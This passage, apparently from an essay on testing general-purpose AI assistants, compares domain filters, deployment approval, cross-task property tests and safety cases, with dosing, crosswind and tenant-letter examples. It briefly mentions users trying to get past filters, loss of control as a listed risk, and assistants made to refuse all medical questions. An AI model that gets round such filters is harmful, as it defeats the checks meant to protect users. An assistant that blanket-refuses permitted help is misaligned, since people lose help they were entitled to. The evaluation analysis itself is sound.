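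Developers can enforce the boundary outside the model instead. A separate filter could block questions outside the domain, and ordinary software could make the critical decisions, as UpDoc's does for insulin. Testers could then set a criterion for the filter, such as letting through fewer than one in 1,000 unsuitable questions. This is better than an instruction, but the unsuitable questions still include everything outside the domain, and some users will try to get past the filter. The method is most convincing when an answer that the filter should have blocked would do little harm. It also changes the product, and people who want help with a fever, a tax form and a birthday speech may keep using an unrestricted assistant.

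### Approving each deployment separately

Regulators could approve the products that companies build from the model rather than the model itself. The AI Act partly works this way, since a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the legal duties of a provider, even if another company made the system. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) likewise discusses health applications built on language models as a group of products whose status developers and regulators need to settle. Each product can have its own intended use, test cases and acceptance criterion.

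An ordinary chat window is also a deployment, and its users decide what it is for. When a parent asks it about a medicine, nobody has applied for approval of that use. Approving specialised products does not affect the advice the parent gets, even if the same model powers both.

A regulator could treat common, foreseeable uses as if the maker had declared them. This would extend the existing requirement that medical risk analysis cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. A developer that knows many people ask its assistant about medicines would have to test those answers, regardless of any disclaimer. The rule would be hard to apply to rare uses, but common uses expose more people to harm. Developers might respond by making their assistants refuse all medical questions, which could leave some users with worse information.

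EASA offers a useful way to decide which uses need the most evidence. It suggests that an AI tool in an aviation organisation may need no qualification, a form of approval, if someone fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output for safety without such a check, the evidence should match the risk. A user can read a letter before sending it, but a parent who asks about a dose may have no way to check the answer. Because this principle depends on what people do with an answer, a maker cannot avoid it by declaring no function. It also requires evidence that people do check, which Boeing lacked when it relied on pilots to correct MCAS.

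Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need a new route for "generalized" decision support. They also mention approving the company instead of each product, but warn that this might not ensure safety and effectiveness. The FDA tried a related idea in a pilot programme that ended in 2022, and concluded that the approach would need a change in the law. A well-run company is more likely to find its mistakes, but patients cannot infer from its good procedures how often its assistant gets a dose wrong.

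### Testing properties that should hold in every task

Some behaviour is desirable whatever the user asks, so testers can check for it without a list of everything the assistant may do. For example, an assistant should recognise an emergency, avoid inventing sources, and ask for a missing fact if the answer depends on it. The FDA's proposed competency tests for generative devices cover several such behaviours.

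But the properties themselves must be specified carefully. In Weissman and colleagues' emergency scenarios, GPT-4 violated the rule against specific directives when it advised giving naloxone, the standard antidote, for an opioid overdose. Most people would call this the right advice, and the researchers accept that bystanders commonly give such help. An assistant that passed every test of this rule could therefore be more dangerous than one that failed.

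The study also shows why testers need a good oracle. The researchers judged all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate, but in their list of selected recommendations, Llama 3 suggests aspirin for a stroke, an allergic emergency and an opioid overdose. First-aid advice is generally not to give aspirin for a suspected stroke, because the stroke may be caused by a bleed, which aspirin can worsen. A test that checked only whether the model told the user to call for help would miss the aspirin advice.

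Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) raise a broader objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the world but only has rooms of odd, limited collections. Researchers had treated ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general progress. Raji and colleagues argue that these are particular collections of tasks, and that nobody had shown that success on them represents general ability. They recommend using benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and adding other methods, such as analysing errors and testing particular behaviours.

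*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that many did not clearly define or represent the ability they claimed to measure. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. They used these ratings to build ability profiles for 15 models, and found that such ratings could predict success on individual questions, including questions from unfamiliar tasks. This is evidence that testers can learn something about one task from another. But predicting most answers well is much easier than predicting a rare and dangerous error, and the method still needs questions with known answers for calibration.

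Testers can avoid claiming general ability by making the task another variable in the test. They might choose 30 kinds of emergency and hide each in 20 kinds of request, from recipes to homework, with five wordings of each combination, for a total of 3,000 conversations. If the assistant notices every emergency, and the results are close to independent, it probably misses fewer than one in 1,000 in this mix. The claim covers only the listed emergencies and kinds of request, but the test is far more informative than one made up entirely of obviously medical questions.

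### Testing for specified severe harms

The major developers already test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities before release. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a model needs if it reaches one. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, is similar. It requires signatories to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. Signatories therefore need an acceptance criterion even though the model has no declared function.

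The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Providers must record these assignments in their safety frameworks. The Commission's report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers the qualifications and independence that outside testers should have.

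Developers can present the results in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use and environment. For a general-purpose model, the safety case addresses a list of severe harms instead of a given use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument. A developer may argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, that the model would not cause it despite being able to, or that a credible AI adviser judges the model safe.

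The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability is the easiest to test. Suppose 100 untrained volunteers use the model to attempt a harmless substitute for a dangerous laboratory task, and all fail. By the rule of three, the success rate for similar people is probably below 3%. But if 1,000 such people tried the real task, as many as 30 might succeed. The result also applies only to the time, tools and instructions the volunteers had. As models improve, developers can rely on this argument less often and have to show that their safeguards work instead. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with weapons development. The company had set the threshold in advance, so it could act on an inconclusive result.

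Users learn little about ordinary mistakes from these tests. An assistant could pass all of them and still give parents the wrong dose, since a dosing error is not among the severe harms on the list. Supporters of safety cases can reply that they are testing only for the worst outcomes. In terms of the Overarching Properties, such a test resembles an argument for Innocuity, limited to the harms on the list. Passing it does not establish Intent, though failing it can be a reason to refuse a model.

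### One assistant, three requests

Consider three requests to the same assistant. A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a three-year-old. A student pilot asks for the crosswind limit of a Cessna 172, meaning how strong a wind from the side it can land in. A tenant asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Testers could check at least these claims:

| Claim about the assistant | Test oracle | Population of cases |
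|---|---|---|
| It gives a dose the label allows, or asks for the facts it needs | Product labels, with a pharmacist for exceptions | Parents' questions about listed medicines, across ages, weights, countries and wordings |
| It gives the figure for the named aircraft and explains its status | The aircraft's current manual and the operator's rules | Pilots' questions about listed aircraft, runway conditions and winds |
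| Its letter includes the user's facts and invents none | The user's message, compared with the letter by a reader | Requests for letters from users who agree to share them |
| Its letter is better than the user's own draft | A panel that compares the two without knowing which is which | The same requests, with a draft from each user |

The dose has the clearest oracle, but the parent's question leaves out the syrup's strength. Children's paracetamol syrup commonly contains 120 mg in 5 ml in Britain and 160 mg in 5 ml in the United States. If the child should receive 180 mg, the parent needs 7.5 ml of the British syrup, but the same volume of the American syrup contains 240 mg, a third more than intended. An assistant that answers "7.5 ml" may be right for most people in a British test but wrong for an American parent. The test therefore has to include questions with missing facts and, in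 this case, accept a request for the syrup's strength as correct.

The pilot's question contains a mistake. The handbook for the Cessna 172S, a common version of the aircraft, lists 15 knots as the strongest crosswind demonstrated in testing, but not as a limit. The student's flying school may set a lower figure that is binding. An answer of "15 knots" matches the handbook but could mislead the student, so the oracle must include whether the number is a limit as well as its value. If the student adds that the wind is 20 knots at 40° to the runway, testers can check the arithmetic exactly, since the crosswind is 20 × sin 40°, or about 13 knots. In gusts of 30 knots, it reaches about 19 knots.

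A reader can check the letter for invented facts, but ratings of its quality depend on who is on the panel. Lawyers may prefer a firm letter that lists the landlord's duties, while tenants may prefer a friendly one that gets the boiler repaired sooner. Testers could instead track which letters lead to repairs, though the results would depend heavily on the landlords. On either measure, a good average score for letters would not show whether the assistant answers questions about doses or crosswinds correctly.

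A request for a letter can also reveal a medical emergency. Suppose the tenant mentions that everyone in the flat has had headaches that go away outdoors. This could be carbon monoxide poisoning from the boiler, and the assistant should tell the family to get out and seek help before it offers any letter. A panel that judged only the writing might give the letter full marks even if the assistant never warned the family. Testers can look for this failure by including such details in requests for letters and asking emergency doctors to judge the replies.

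If an assistant is already in use, its developers could also sample real conversations, which would give them an actual population of requests. They would have to sample questions about children's doses separately, because a random sample might contain none.
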